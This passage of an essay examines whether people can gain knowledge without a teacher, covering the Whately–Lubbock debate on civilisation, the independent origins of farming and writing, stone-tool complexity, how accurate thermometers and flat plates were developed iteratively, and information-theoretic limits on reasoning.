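Below that level, Whately thought, people lacked forethought, so a "savage" who was taught to read but remained as careless as before would soon forget how and would never teach his children. But Whately also says that "almost insensible gradations" connect the lowest and highest states of society. If the differences are that small, and people at higher levels can advance unaided, he needs to explain why people at lower levels can't. Lack of forethought is a poor explanation, because he also observed that people in cold countries have to store food and build shelters to survive the winter. They can apparently learn some forethought from these conditions without a teacher.

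### Lubbock's reply

John Lubbock defended the opposite view in *On the Origin of Civilisation and the Primitive Condition of Man*, a paper read to the Ethnological Society of London on 26 November 1867, four years after Whately's death. Lubbock was a banker, a member of the Royal Society and a follower of Darwin.

Whately had said that if a people ever civilised itself, we would expect some record of it. Lubbock replied that there couldn't be one. By Whately's definition, "savages" can't write, so they can't record their own rise. If literate visitors came to record it, the people would have a civilised example in front of them, and Whately would not count their rise as unaided. We would therefore have no written cases whether or not any people ever rose unaided, so the lack of them doesn't support premise 1.

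Whately also dismissed cases that had no written record. Some people had suggested the Mandans, a North American people whom they considered more advanced than any of their neighbours. Whately asked how anyone knew that the Mandans belonged to the same race as their neighbours, that they hadn't kept a level from which the others had fallen, or that strangers hadn't taught them long before Columbus. These questions are fair, but anyone can ask them about every case. If leaving them unanswered is enough to dismiss a case, no evidence can count against premise 1.

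Lubbock thought 127 years was much too short for a fair test, since many English fishing villages had hardly changed in that time. The comparison is also flawed because Tasman's crew never got ashore in New Zealand. Maori attacked one of their boats and killed four men, and the ships left, so Tasman could not judge what the inhabitants knew.

The rest of Lubbock's paper gives evidence of local invention. The Peruvians had tamed the llama, and nobody supposed that the first settlers had brought llamas with them. Some North American peoples grew maize, which is native to the Americas. The Australians had the boomerang, which Lubbock believed was unknown to any other people, with one doubtful exception. If it had been a relic of some original civilisation, he argued, other peoples would have inherited it too.

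Lubbock's most interesting evidence is about number words. In many American and African languages the word for five meant "a whole hand", and the word for eleven meant something like "one to the foot". A Zulu speaker who counted on his fingers started with the little finger of the left hand. Six was *tatisitupa*, "take the thumb", because the count moved to the thumb of the other hand, and the word for seven came from *komba*, "to point", because it used the forefinger. Words in constant use change over the centuries until nobody can tell what they once meant. Lubbock inferred that these numerals were fairly recent, because their original meanings were still obvious, and that they were local, because those meanings were in the speakers' own language. A people that had inherited its numbers from a lost civilisation would have had words whose meanings were no longer recognisable and had no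 connection to fingers.

This is better evidence than a traveller's report that a people had recently learned something, because an earlier visitor may have missed it. Early Spanish writers said that the people of the Ladrone Islands in the Pacific had no fire, but later travellers found that they did. Lubbock, like nearly everyone else, accepted that the Spaniards had made a mistake.

### Tylor and Whately's defenders

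The anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed in *The Development of Culture*, a chapter of his *Primitive Culture* (1871), that civilisation developed before writing through the same kinds of process as it did afterwards. Written history shows modern European civilisation growing out of medieval civilisation, which grew out of the civilisations of Greece, Assyria and Egypt. Geologists assume that rivers wore away rock in the past as they do now, and anyone who believes otherwise has to give a reason. In the same way, Tylor said, anyone who thinks that human thought once followed different laws must produce evidence. He complained that Whately had settled the question simply by appealing to a miracle.

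Tylor also argued that progress must come before decline, since people can't lose a culture they haven't gained. This is true, but it doesn't refute Whately, who held that people had gained the first arts as a gift. The appeal to known processes is stronger. It shifts the burden of proof to those who say there was a teacher, though it doesn't prove that there wasn't one.

Whately still had defenders. In *On Civilization, Moral and Material* (1870), James Reddie used the boomerang as evidence against Lubbock. He said that the Aboriginal Australians of his day knew how to make and throw it but could not have invented it or understood why it flies as it does. He concluded that either their ancestors had been superior to them or they had got it from a more advanced people, and he had heard that boomerangs appear in Egyptian sculpture. In *On the Evolution of Savages by Degradation* (1885), the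 Reverend F. A. Allen similarly asked how such people could have discovered arrow poisons or how to make fire.

Reddie weakened his own case by adding that few British mathematicians could explain the boomerang either. If people can make and throw one without the theory, people could also have invented it without the theory. A hunter could throw many curved sticks, notice that one flies unusually well, and copy its shape. A similar process could have produced Allen's poisons, though it would have harmed some of the people who tested them.

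The argument angered people because much more was at stake than the history of tools. The Duke of Argyll's *Primeval Man* (1869) opens with the exchange between Whately and Lubbock. The Spectator's review of the book reported that the theory of slow development drove some orthodox theologians to angry ridicule and others to a fury that made them look afraid of the theory.

### The ranking that both sides took for granted

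Whately, Lubbock, Tylor and Reddie all ranked living peoples, with Europeans at the top and Australians, Tasmanians and Fuegians near the bottom. They disagreed only about whether the people at the bottom had fallen there or had never risen. Lubbock wrote of "the lower races", and Tylor thought it fair to compare "savages" to children in intellect and morals. Tylor was less extreme than some. According to the University of Alabama's *Social Evolutionism*, he believed peoples everywhere were equally capable of progress. But he expected them all to pass through the same stages, from savagery through barbarism to civilisation.

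The ranking was false as well as insulting. Living hunter-gatherers have as long a history as everyone else, and their ancestors learned and forgot things throughout it. Many of the supposed facts about them were careless, such as Lubbock's claims that whole peoples had no religion, or had names for every species of tree but no word for "tree". So neither side had good reason to treat a nineteenth-century Aboriginal Australian as an example of the first human beings. Archaeologists can investigate whether the first people needed a teacher without relying on the ranking, because they can study the people of the past directly.

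### How Lubbock's evidence has held up

Lubbock's worst mistake was about pottery. He reported that nobody had found a fragment of it in Australia, New Zealand or the Polynesian islands. Broken pots last almost forever, and he thought it extremely improbable that any people would lose such an easy and useful art. He concluded that the inhabitants had never had it, and so were not descended from a more advanced people.

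Archaeologists have since found plenty of pottery in Polynesia. The ancestors of the Polynesians made pottery in the islands near New Guinea more than 3,000 years ago and took it to Tonga and Samoa. Over the centuries their pots became plainer, and by about 1,500 years ago they had stopped making them. Their descendants settled Hawaii and New Zealand without pottery. A shortage of clay can't be the whole reason, since Samoa has clay. People may have found that earth ovens, wooden bowls and coconut shells worked well enough. Lubbock was also wrong about Australia. In 2024 archaeologists reported locally made pottery about 2,000 to 3,000 years old from an island off Queensland.

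People have also lost skills other than pottery. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described Pacific islands whose people had given up pottery, the bow or even the canoe, and archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians lost several skills. In 2015 the linguists Kevin Zhou and Claire Bowern reconstructed the history of Australian number words and found that languages had lost them as well as gained them, although Lubbock had been equally sure that nobody would unlearn how to count.

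So Whately's side was right that people can lose useful arts. But this doesn't support premise 1, which is about whether people can gain them. Losing one art also doesn't show a general decline, since the Polynesians who had no pots were among the best navigators in the world.

Lubbock's evidence for invention has held up better, with some corrections. Herders in the Andes did domesticate the llama. Farmers in Mexico bred maize from a wild grass called teosinte about 9,000 years ago. The peoples further north got maize from the south, so the example of independent invention is the Mexican farmers. Reddie was right that the Egyptians had throwing sticks similar to the boomerang, as did people in Europe and India. But archaeologists have dug up Australian boomerangs that are about 10,000 years old, roughly twice as old as the Egyptian state, so the Australians could not have learned from Egyptian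 sculptors.

### Farming and writing began more than once

Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and nobody farmed until about 12,000 years ago, so Whately was wrong to believe that the first people were herdsmen and cultivators. Farming started in several places, from local wild plants and animals. The dates below are approximate, and archaeologists still revise them.

| Region | Early crops and animals | First farming |
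|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | Wheat, barley, sheep, goats | 11,000 years ago |
| Mexico | Squash, later maize | 10,000 years ago |
| China | Millet, rice | 9,000 years ago |
| New Guinea | Taro, bananas | 7,000 years ago |
| The Andes | Potatoes, quinoa, llamas | 6,000 years ago |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot | 5,000 years ago |

The Americas are the clearest case. The ancestors of the first Americans left Asia at least 15,000 years ago, before there were any farmers to learn from, and the rising sea later covered the land that had joined the continents. Even if a visitor from Asia had brought the idea of planting seeds, he couldn't have brought knowledge of maize, because teosinte, its wild ancestor, didn't grow there. An ear of teosinte is a few centimetres long, with about a dozen hard-cased kernels, and little about it suggests that it could become a staple food.

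Isolation is a matter of degree, and some cases are less clear than others. The sweet potato, which Whately mentions among the crops of New Zealand, is a South American plant, so Polynesians must have got it, directly or indirectly, from across the Pacific. That contact probably happened less than 1,500 years ago, thousands of years too late to explain the beginning of farming in the Andes. It is harder to show that early farmers in Asia knew nothing of each other.

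People also invented writing more than once. Scribes in Mesopotamia were using it about 5,200 years ago, the earliest surviving Chinese texts are about 3,200 years old, and people in southern Mexico and its neighbours had writing by about 2,500 years ago. Experts disagree about whether Egypt got the idea from Mesopotamia. Nobody has found a plausible route by which the idea could have reached Mexico, and the signs used there have nothing in common with Asian ones.

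People sometimes borrow only the idea of an invention, which falls between inventing it independently and being taught it. Allen dismissed the Cherokee writing system because the Cherokee had long been in contact with Europeans. Its inventor, Sequoyah, had seen English writing but couldn't read it. He knew that marks could stand for speech, and he worked out by himself which marks should stand for which Cherokee syllables. Lubbock described a similar case among the Vai of West Africa. In both cases, outsiders supplied the knowledge that writing was possible, which is valuable because it gives an inventor a reason to try, but they did not supply the system itself.

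Someone who shares Whately's view could argue that God taught the ancestors of all these peoples to talk, plan and make fire before they spread across the world, and that they later invented farming and writing on their own. Archaeological evidence of early maize can't rule this out. But anyone who argues this has given up the teaching version as a claim about *advanced* knowledge. They accept that people who had no crops, metals or writing went on to acquire all of them, along with mathematics and medicine, without a teacher who already knew them.

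### Did the earliest tools need a teacher?

Stone tools are the best evidence of whether people needed help with the very first steps, because they survive from long before our species existed. In a 2024 paper, the archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault compared how people and their ancestors made stone tools over the last 3.3 million years. They wanted to estimate when *cumulative culture* began, meaning the build-up of improvements over generations until the result exceeds what one individual could invent alone.

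They measured the complexity of a toolmaking method by counting its procedural units, the distinct steps that each contribute to the finished tool. Striking a flake off a stone is one step, and grinding down the edge before striking is another. A toolmaker who strikes off fifty flakes in the same way has used only one kind of step.

As a baseline for comparing step counts, Paige and Perreault estimated how complex a method can get without cumulative culture. They used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stone tools made by modern people with no training, and experiments in which the flaking was random. These methods had between one and six steps.

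The ancient methods stayed within this range until about 1.8 million years ago. From then until about 600,000 years ago they had four to seven steps, which is not significantly above the range. The number of steps then rose quickly, to as many as eighteen in some methods. Paige and Perreault concluded that our ancestors were relying on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if toolmaking had begun with a lesson from someone much more advanced. An untrained person or an ape could come up with tools like the oldest ones, and there is no early peak from which later toolmakers declined. The slow start also shows how little Whately could have learned from New Zealand, since his 127 years are a tiny fraction of the 2.7 million years before methods clearly passed the baseline.

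The measure counts steps without accounting for their difficulty. The untrained people in the experiments had also grown up surrounded by tools, which may have made the baseline too high. If so, cumulative culture could have begun earlier. Wood, fibre and speech have left hardly any trace from these periods, so a toolmaker who used a simple method may have known much that archaeologists can't see.

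The toolmakers also changed. Those of 3.3 million years ago had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, while those of 600,000 years ago had brains approaching the size of ours. Natural selection improved what toolmakers were born with while they were improving their tools, so the record doesn't show one kind of learner getting further from the same starting knowledge. Better tools may in turn have favoured bigger brains. Natural selection is an outside influence, but it isn't a teacher, because it has no knowledge of how to make a hand axe to pass on.

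None of this excludes a teacher who left no trace, such as a visitor who came 600,000 years ago and explained how to prepare the edge of a stone before striking it. But the visitor would have taught people only a few steps more than they were already using, then left them to spend hundreds of thousands of years working out the rest. Anyone who proposes such a visitor also has to say who taught the visitor. Whately could answer that God needs no teacher, but then at least one mind has advanced knowledge that it didn't get from anyone else, and the teaching version of the argument needs a separate reason why no human mind could gain such knowledge without a teacher.

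## How did crude tools and measures lead to accurate ones?

A thermometer can be checked against a more accurate one, but when the first accurate thermometer was made, there was no better one to check it against. According to the teaching version of the argument, advanced knowledge can come only from someone who already has it. If accuracy could likewise come only from something more accurate, we would have no accurate instruments.

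Historians know in some detail how people who started with crude tools learned to measure temperature accurately and to make accurate flat surfaces. The main source for temperature is *Inventing Temperature* (2004) by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge.

### From hands to thermoscopes

People judged temperature by touch before they had any device for it. Touch easily distinguishes snow from hot soup, but it can give contradictory results. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold water, then put both into a bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second.

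Early experimenters noticed that liquid in a narrow glass tube rose when the air felt warmer and fell when it felt colder. Such a tube, with no numbers on it, is called a *thermoscope*. It gives only one reading in the lukewarm bucket, and it can show which of two baths is warmer, but not by how much.

In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang points out that people first accepted the thermoscope because it agreed with their sensations, and later trusted it over those sensations. Agreement with touch could count in the thermoscope's favour, even though touch is unreliable, because touch only had to be right most of the time. It was good enough to show that the thermoscope's liquid rises with warmth. Once people knew that, they could use the liquid in cases where touch gave conflicting results, and they did not need a third, better instrument to choose between touch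 and the thermoscope.

Chang calls this attitude the "principle of respect". NYU's lecture notes on the book, *Inventing Temperature*, explain that a new standard may contradict the old one in particular cases, but has to agree with it well enough to be a plausible replacement. For example, nobody would have accepted a thermoscope whose liquid usually rose in snow and fell beside a fire.

*Epistemic iteration* is Chang's term for using an imperfect standard to build a better one, and then using the better one to correct the first. He compares it to his scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to notice the scratches.

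### Finding fixed points

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard. To make their readings comparable, makers needed *fixed points*, things that are always at the same temperature. They tried the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear.

A thermoscope is enough to test these candidates. If the liquid stops at the same mark whenever ice melts, melting ice is a plausible fixed point, even though the mark has no number yet. The greatest heat of summer fails this test because the liquid stops at a different mark each year.

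The boiling point of water, used to calibrate thermometers, varies with air pressure, which makers could allow for, but it also varies with the vessel. The French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and 100.0°C in metal, and that adding iron filings to the glass vessel lowered the temperature to 100.0°C. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, suspected that dissolved air made water bubble too early. He spent most of his waking hours for four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

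The chemist Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. This worked much better. In 1842 François Marcet found that even when water was boiling at over 105°C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C.

### Which fluid expands evenly?

With two fixed points, a maker can mark 0 and 100 on the tube and divide the space between them into equal parts. The scale is accurate only if the fluid expands evenly as it warms, and not all fluids do. The NYU notes reproduce figures for three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

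Chang argues that anyone who wants to know which is right faces a circle:

1. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so they have to infer it from something they can observe, such as the volume of mercury.
2. The inference requires a law that relates volume to temperature.
3. To test the law, they have to compare volumes with temperatures.
4. To measure the temperatures, they need a thermometer that they already trust.

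A theory of heat could supply the law, but physicists would need a trustworthy thermometer to test the theory.

De Luc tried to avoid the circle by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he assumed would end up halfway between them, or 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his method assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton thought the mixture was hotter than De Luc supposed, René-Just Haüy thought it was cooler, and they couldn't settle the matter without a thermometer already known to be accurate.

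In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault built several thermometers of the same type, varied their construction, and checked whether they agreed with each other, a property he called *comparability*. If a situation can have only one temperature, a type of thermometer that gives two readings for it can't be accurate. Regnault could detect the inaccuracy without knowing which reading was closer to the true temperature.

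| What Regnault compared | Readings near the top of the range (°C) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury in two kinds of glass | 360.50 and 354.00 | 6.50 |
| Air at two densities | 339.68 and 339.39 | 0.29 |
| Air and a different gas | 320.68 and 317.73 | 2.95 |

Air thermometers passed the test, but mercury thermometers failed, largely because glass also expands and some kinds expand more than others. As the last row shows, Regnault couldn't conclude that every gas would pass, so he recommended air in particular for temperatures above 100°C.

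His air thermometer still relied on mercury thermometers, which he had found inadequate, to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was justified because the tubes held so little air that even a large error in its temperature would hardly change the final result. Mercury was also fairly reliable at the lower temperatures in the tubes.

### Kelvin's absolute scale

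Regnault had shown that air thermometers were consistent, but not that air expands evenly. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote in 1848 that the air scale was, strictly speaking, only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

He found one in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives out the rest to a cold body. Carnot had argued that if an engine has no friction and wastes no heat, its efficiency depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, whatever fluid is inside it. In 1854 Thomson used this to define temperature:

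*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂,

where *Q*₁ is the heat that the engine takes in at temperature *T*₁ and *Q*₂ is the heat that it gives out at *T*₂. If a perfect engine takes in four units of heat and gives out three, the cold body has three quarters of the temperature of the hot one. This replaced a definition that Thomson had proposed six years earlier, when he still believed with Carnot that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water through a mill. James Joule had persuaded him that some of the heat turns into work.

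Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson forced gases through a narrow opening instead. An ideal gas, whose expansion would follow the absolute scale exactly, would stay at the same temperature. Real gases usually cool a little, and Joule and Thomson used the amount of cooling to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. But the calculation relied on temperatures from ordinary thermometers, so the method seems circular again.

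An example that Chang takes from Daniel Fahrenheit shows how a wrong starting value can still lead to an accurate measurement. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the mixing vessel warmed or cooled them. He could have avoided this by starting with the vessel at the temperature of the mixture, but he didn't know that temperature yet. Suppose that the fluids alone would settle at 40°, that the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity, and that it starts at 50°. The result is then 41°. If he repeats the experiment with the vessel at 41°, he gets 40.1°, and the next attempt gives 40.01°. Each round starts from a wrong value, but only a tenth of the error carries over into the result.

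Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier corrected the air thermometer in a similar way. Their starting point, as the NYU notes set it out, was a law for real gases,

*pv* = (1 − *φ*)*RT*,

where *p* is pressure, *v* is volume, *R* is a constant and *φ* measures how far the gas falls short of an ideal one. First they treated the air thermometer as correct and used Joule and Thomson's results to estimate that

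*φ* = 0.001173 (*p*/*p*₀)(*T*₀/*T*)³,

where *p*₀ is standard pressure and *T*₀ is the temperature of melting ice. They could then put *φ* into the gas law, recalibrate the thermometer, and use the new readings to improve the estimate of *φ*.

Near the temperature of melting ice, *φ* is about 0.12%. Because *φ* depends on the cube of the temperature, a 1% error in the air thermometer makes *φ* wrong by about 3%. But 3% of 0.12% is less than 0.004%, so one round of correction removes nearly all of the original error. The method would have worked even if the thermometer had been much less accurate.

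This arithmetic doesn't remove any mistakes Joule and Thomson may have made in measuring the cooling. Chang also insists that one small correction isn't enough. Physicists have to check that the corrections keep getting smaller, and that thermometers with different gases converge on the same values.

The essay *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) presents the Kelvin scale as a model of good measurement. The laws of thermodynamics take their simple, familiar form only on that scale. The essay treats this as the scale's ultimate validation, but not as certain proof.

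### Three plates

Engineers need flat surfaces to guide their machines and check their work. The easy way to test a surface is to lay it against one that is already flat, but the first flat surface, like the first thermometer, had no existing standard to be checked against.

The English engineer Joseph Whitworth made accurate surface plates by working on three together. He was following Henry Maudslay, a toolmaker he had worked for, according to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*. In Whitworth's account, quoted by Grace's Guide, he put colouring matter on one plate and laid another on top, so that the colour rubbed off onto the second plate's high spots. He scraped them down and tried again until the colour spread evenly and the two surfaces fitted.

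Two surfaces that fit need not be flat, because a bulge fits into a hollow of the same depth. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the curvatures of plates A, B and C, positive for a bulge and negative for a hollow. Two plates fit face to face when their curvatures add up to zero. If every pair fits, then

*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + *c* = 0.

The first equation gives *b* = −*a*, and the second then gives *c* = *a*. Putting this into the third gives 2*a* = 0, so *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. With only two plates, the single equation *a* + *b* = 0 allows any curvature.

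Suppose A bulges by three hundredths of a millimetre, and Whitworth has scraped B to fit A and then C to fit B. B is now hollow by three hundredths, and C bulges by three. When he puts A and C together, they touch in the middle and leave a gap of six at the edges. Since both fit B, they must have the same error, so he should scrape them equally until they fit each other. Chest of Books' *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers* gives this rule, with the third plate as the "arbiter". If he takes exactly three off each bulge, both plates are flat. If he takes four off A and two off C, they fit each other, but A is hollow by one and C bulges by one, so no single plate B can fit both. He has to repeat the process, but the error is already a third of what it was.

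A saddle-shaped twist can survive all three comparisons. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* shows this with three square sheets of paper, a demonstration it credits to Jim Ash. The sheets are all marked alike, with two opposite corners "high" and the other two "low". When you turn one sheet over and lay it on another, edge to edge, each high corner meets a low one. Plates with twists *p* and *q* fit when *p* = *q*, so three equally twisted plates all fit. Giving one plate a quarter turn swaps its high and low corners, so the plates then fit only when *p* = −*q*, and they can fit in both positions only if the twists are zero.

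"Zero" here means too small for the colouring matter to show. Within that limit, Whitworth could tell when he had finished, unlike the learner who guesses multiples and never knows whether the next example will prove the guess wrong.

A screw-cutting lathe can cut a screw more accurate than its own lead screw, the long screw that moves the cutting tool along a turning rod. The nut that carries the tool grips many of the lead screw's threads at once, which partly averages out their errors. If it grips twenty-five threads with independent errors, the average error is roughly a fifth of a typical thread's. The machinist can then install the new screw as the lead screw and cut a better one. Averaging doesn't help if every thread is too long by the same proportion. To correct that, the machinist has to compare the screw with something else, such as a ruled scale, and adjust the gears.

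### Could agreement be shared error?

If two thermometers have errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ at a true temperature *T*, the difference between their readings is

(*T* + *e*₁) − (*T* + *e*₂) = *e*₁ − *e*₂.

If two thermometers give different readings of the same temperature, an observer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true temperature. Length standards provide another example. In *On the Error in Standards of Linear Measure*, Henry Kater reports that rulers which should have matched did not. He traced the discrepancy to the thickness of one of the bars, which nobody had thought to allow for.

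The same equation supports an objection. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are equal, they cancel out too, however large they are. Instruments could therefore agree perfectly and all be wrong, like the recounts that miss the same goat behind a rock.

Air thermometers shared a small error that comparing more of them would not have revealed. Regnault's two air thermometers differed by no more than 0.29 degrees, but Joule and Thomson later calculated that an air thermometer reads about 0.41 degrees low at 300°C. The shared error was therefore larger than any difference between the two instruments.

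People can look for errors that their instruments share by changing how they compare them. The quarter turn does this for twisted plates, because it makes equal errors add up instead of cancelling out. With thermometers, people can instead compare kinds that work in different ways. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces an electric current when its two junctions differ in temperature. All gave about −40°C. The modern figure is −38.8°C, so the readings were slightly off, but probably much closer than if they had agreed by coincidence.

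The potter Josiah Wedgwood had a harder time measuring the heat of furnaces, which he did by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to the NYU notes, Chang judges that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. This agreement is a good reason to prefer them, but it doesn't prove them accurate, since several methods can rest on the same false assumption.

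The objection is right that agreement never guarantees accuracy, but the impossibility argument holds only if people can't improve on their first instruments. A thermometer that is 0.41 degrees out at 300°C is far more accurate than a hand. Chang doesn't claim that iteration leads to the absolute truth, or even that it always produces progress. He thinks alchemy, at least as a search for gold and eternal life, was a dead end.

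### What the world contributed

All of these people got feedback from the world, but no one who already had an accurate thermometer or a flat plate taught them.

Thermometer makers relied on fluids that expand with warmth, and on events that happen at nearly the same temperature each time. They were partly lucky. Ordinary water boils close to 100°C partly because it contains dissolved air, which De Luc had worked hard to remove. Dust helps make steam reliable in a similar way. In the 1880s John Aitken found that steam without dust can cool below its usual temperature without condensing, so makers had relied on dusty air for a century without knowing it. The world also determined the results of the tests. Regnault chose to look for agreement, but whether the air thermometers agreed was not up to him. If no type had passed his test, or if two types had passed and contradicted each other, the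 test would not have shown which type to trust.

He did make one assumption that he hadn't learned from any experiment, that a situation has only one temperature. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but that we can't take seriously a physical quantity that violates it.

To make the plates, Whitworth needed two things from the physical world, iron stiff enough to keep its shape and patches of colour that showed where two surfaces touched. He could see from the patches where to scrape next. He couldn't learn from them that two plates that fit each other might both be curved, or that three plates that all fit one another must be flat, but he could have worked that out before he touched any iron.

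## Can thinking alone add knowledge?

If Whitworth worked out the rule about three plates at his desk, he learned something new without looking at any iron. According to the closed-system version of the argument, a learner with no external input can't learn anything this way.

The biologist Peter Medawar called a similar claim a law. *Conservation of Information Made Simple*, published by Evolution News & Views, a site that promotes intelligent design, traces the name "Law of Conservation of Information" to his book *The Limits of Science* (1984). As quoted in LearnTheBible's *Law of Conservation of Information*, the law is that no process of reasoning "can enlarge the information content of the axioms and premises or observation statements" it starts from. Two theorems in information theory, the mathematical study of how much a receiver can learn from a message, sound much like Medawar's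 law.

### Goats in a far valley

Suppose a herder wants to know how many goats are in a far valley. She knows only that there are between one and eight, and she thinks each number equally likely. She could find the number with three well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so she lacks three bits of information. A messenger who has been to the valley remembers only whether there were more than four goats, so his report gives her one bit. Even if she thinks about it for a year, she will still have at most one bit about the number of goats.

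Let *X* be the number of goats, *Y* the messenger's report, and *Z* whatever the herder concludes from it. The notation *X* → *Y* → *Z* means that *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. *Entropy*, written *H*(*X*), is a measure of uncertainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it. Here it is three bits. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once someone knows *Y*, which is two bits. The *mutual information* between *X* and *Y* is the difference:

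*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*) = 3 − 2 = 1.

The *data processing inequality* is the theorem that

if *X* → *Y* → *Z*, then *I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what *Y* and *Z* together reveal about *X*, depending on which comes first, and they must give the same total:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*).

The second term on the left is the information *Z* adds about *X* once *Y* is known. It is zero because *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I*(*X*;*Z*) can't be larger than *I*(*X*;*Y*).

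*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) says informally that you can't know what someone forgot before you heard about it. It adds that information can still appear along the way, whenever one message can turn into several different ones. If the herder tosses ten coins after hearing the report, she has ten new bits, but none is about the goats.

### The digits of π

The other theorem concerns single strings of symbols and doesn't involve probability. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. Let *f* be any procedure that a computer can carry out on *x*, and *K*(*f*) the length of the shortest program for it. Then

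*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on *x* or *f*. To see why, take the shortest program for *x*, attach the shortest program for *f*, and add a few lines that pass the output of one to the other. The result prints *f*(*x*), so the shortest program for *f*(*x*) can't be any longer.

A typical string of a million random digits has a complexity of about 3.3 million bits. The first million digits of π look just as random, but a short program can print them, using a formula such as the one John Machin found in 1706:

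π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239).

A program that prints a trillion digits of π differs from one that prints a million only in its stopping point, which takes about 40 bits to write instead of 20. Measured by program length, a trillion digits of π contain hardly more information than the formula.

But people who knew the formula did not know the digits. William Shanks spent years calculating π by hand with Machin's formula, and in 1873 published 707 decimal places. In the 1940s, D. F. Ferguson repeated the calculation with a different formula and found that Shanks had made a mistake at the 528th place, which made the last 180 digits useless. Nobody had noticed the mistake for about seventy years.

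Kolmogorov complexity can't capture what Ferguson learned, because it measures a program's length, not its running time. It also misses what people learn by proving theorems. A short program can list everything that follows from a set of axioms by going through all possible proofs in order of length. The complete list is therefore hardly more complex than the axioms, so by this measure anyone who knows the axioms already has every theorem.

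The data processing inequality uses Shannon's measure of information. The 600th digit of π has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero and nothing can carry any information about it, not even a lesson from a teacher who knows the digit. Since being told the digit counts as zero information under this measure, a zero for working it out doesn't show that thinking is useless.

The inequality is still correct, and it limits what the herder can find out about the far valley. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* sensibly argues that more computation can improve a reasoner's access to what the data already imply, but that no amount of it can reveal more about the outside world than the data contain.

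### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers found the same difficulty in ordinary arguments long before information theory existed. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill considered an argument about the Duke of Wellington, who was then still alive: all men are mortal, the duke is a man, so the duke is mortal. Mill objected that nobody could be sure that all men are mortal without already being sure that the duke is, so the argument is circular if offered as a proof.

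Some critics concluded that such arguments, called syllogisms, were useless. Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine reported their complaint in October 1843 that a person who reasons in this circle can't advance, but "may get giddy by the revolution". It named Richard Whately, who also argued for a divine teacher, as the syllogism's most distinguished defender. Mill did not think syllogisms were useless. He thought the real inference goes from the deaths of other people to the duke's, and that "all men are mortal" is a record of that evidence, which saves people from reviewing all those deaths again.

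Mill's charge is fair only when we have to collect cases to establish the general premise. We can show that every multiple of six is even without checking any of them, because six times any number is two times three times that number. Someone who sees this can conclude that 8,214, a multiple of six, is even without having known it beforehand.

It is still puzzling how the conclusion can tell us anything new. D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, quotes a version of this puzzle by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. If the conclusion isn't contained in the premises, the inference isn't valid, and if it is, the inference isn't useful. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called the lack of a good answer a "scandal of deduction".

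The scandal became sharper in the 1950s, when Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed that the information in a sentence is the set of possibilities it excludes. Tomorrow may or may not be rainy and may or may not be windy, which makes four possibilities. "It will rain" excludes two of them, and "it will rain and be windy" excludes three. "It will rain or it won't" excludes none, so it gives no information. In a valid argument, the premises already exclude everything the conclusion excludes, so on this theory no deduction adds information.

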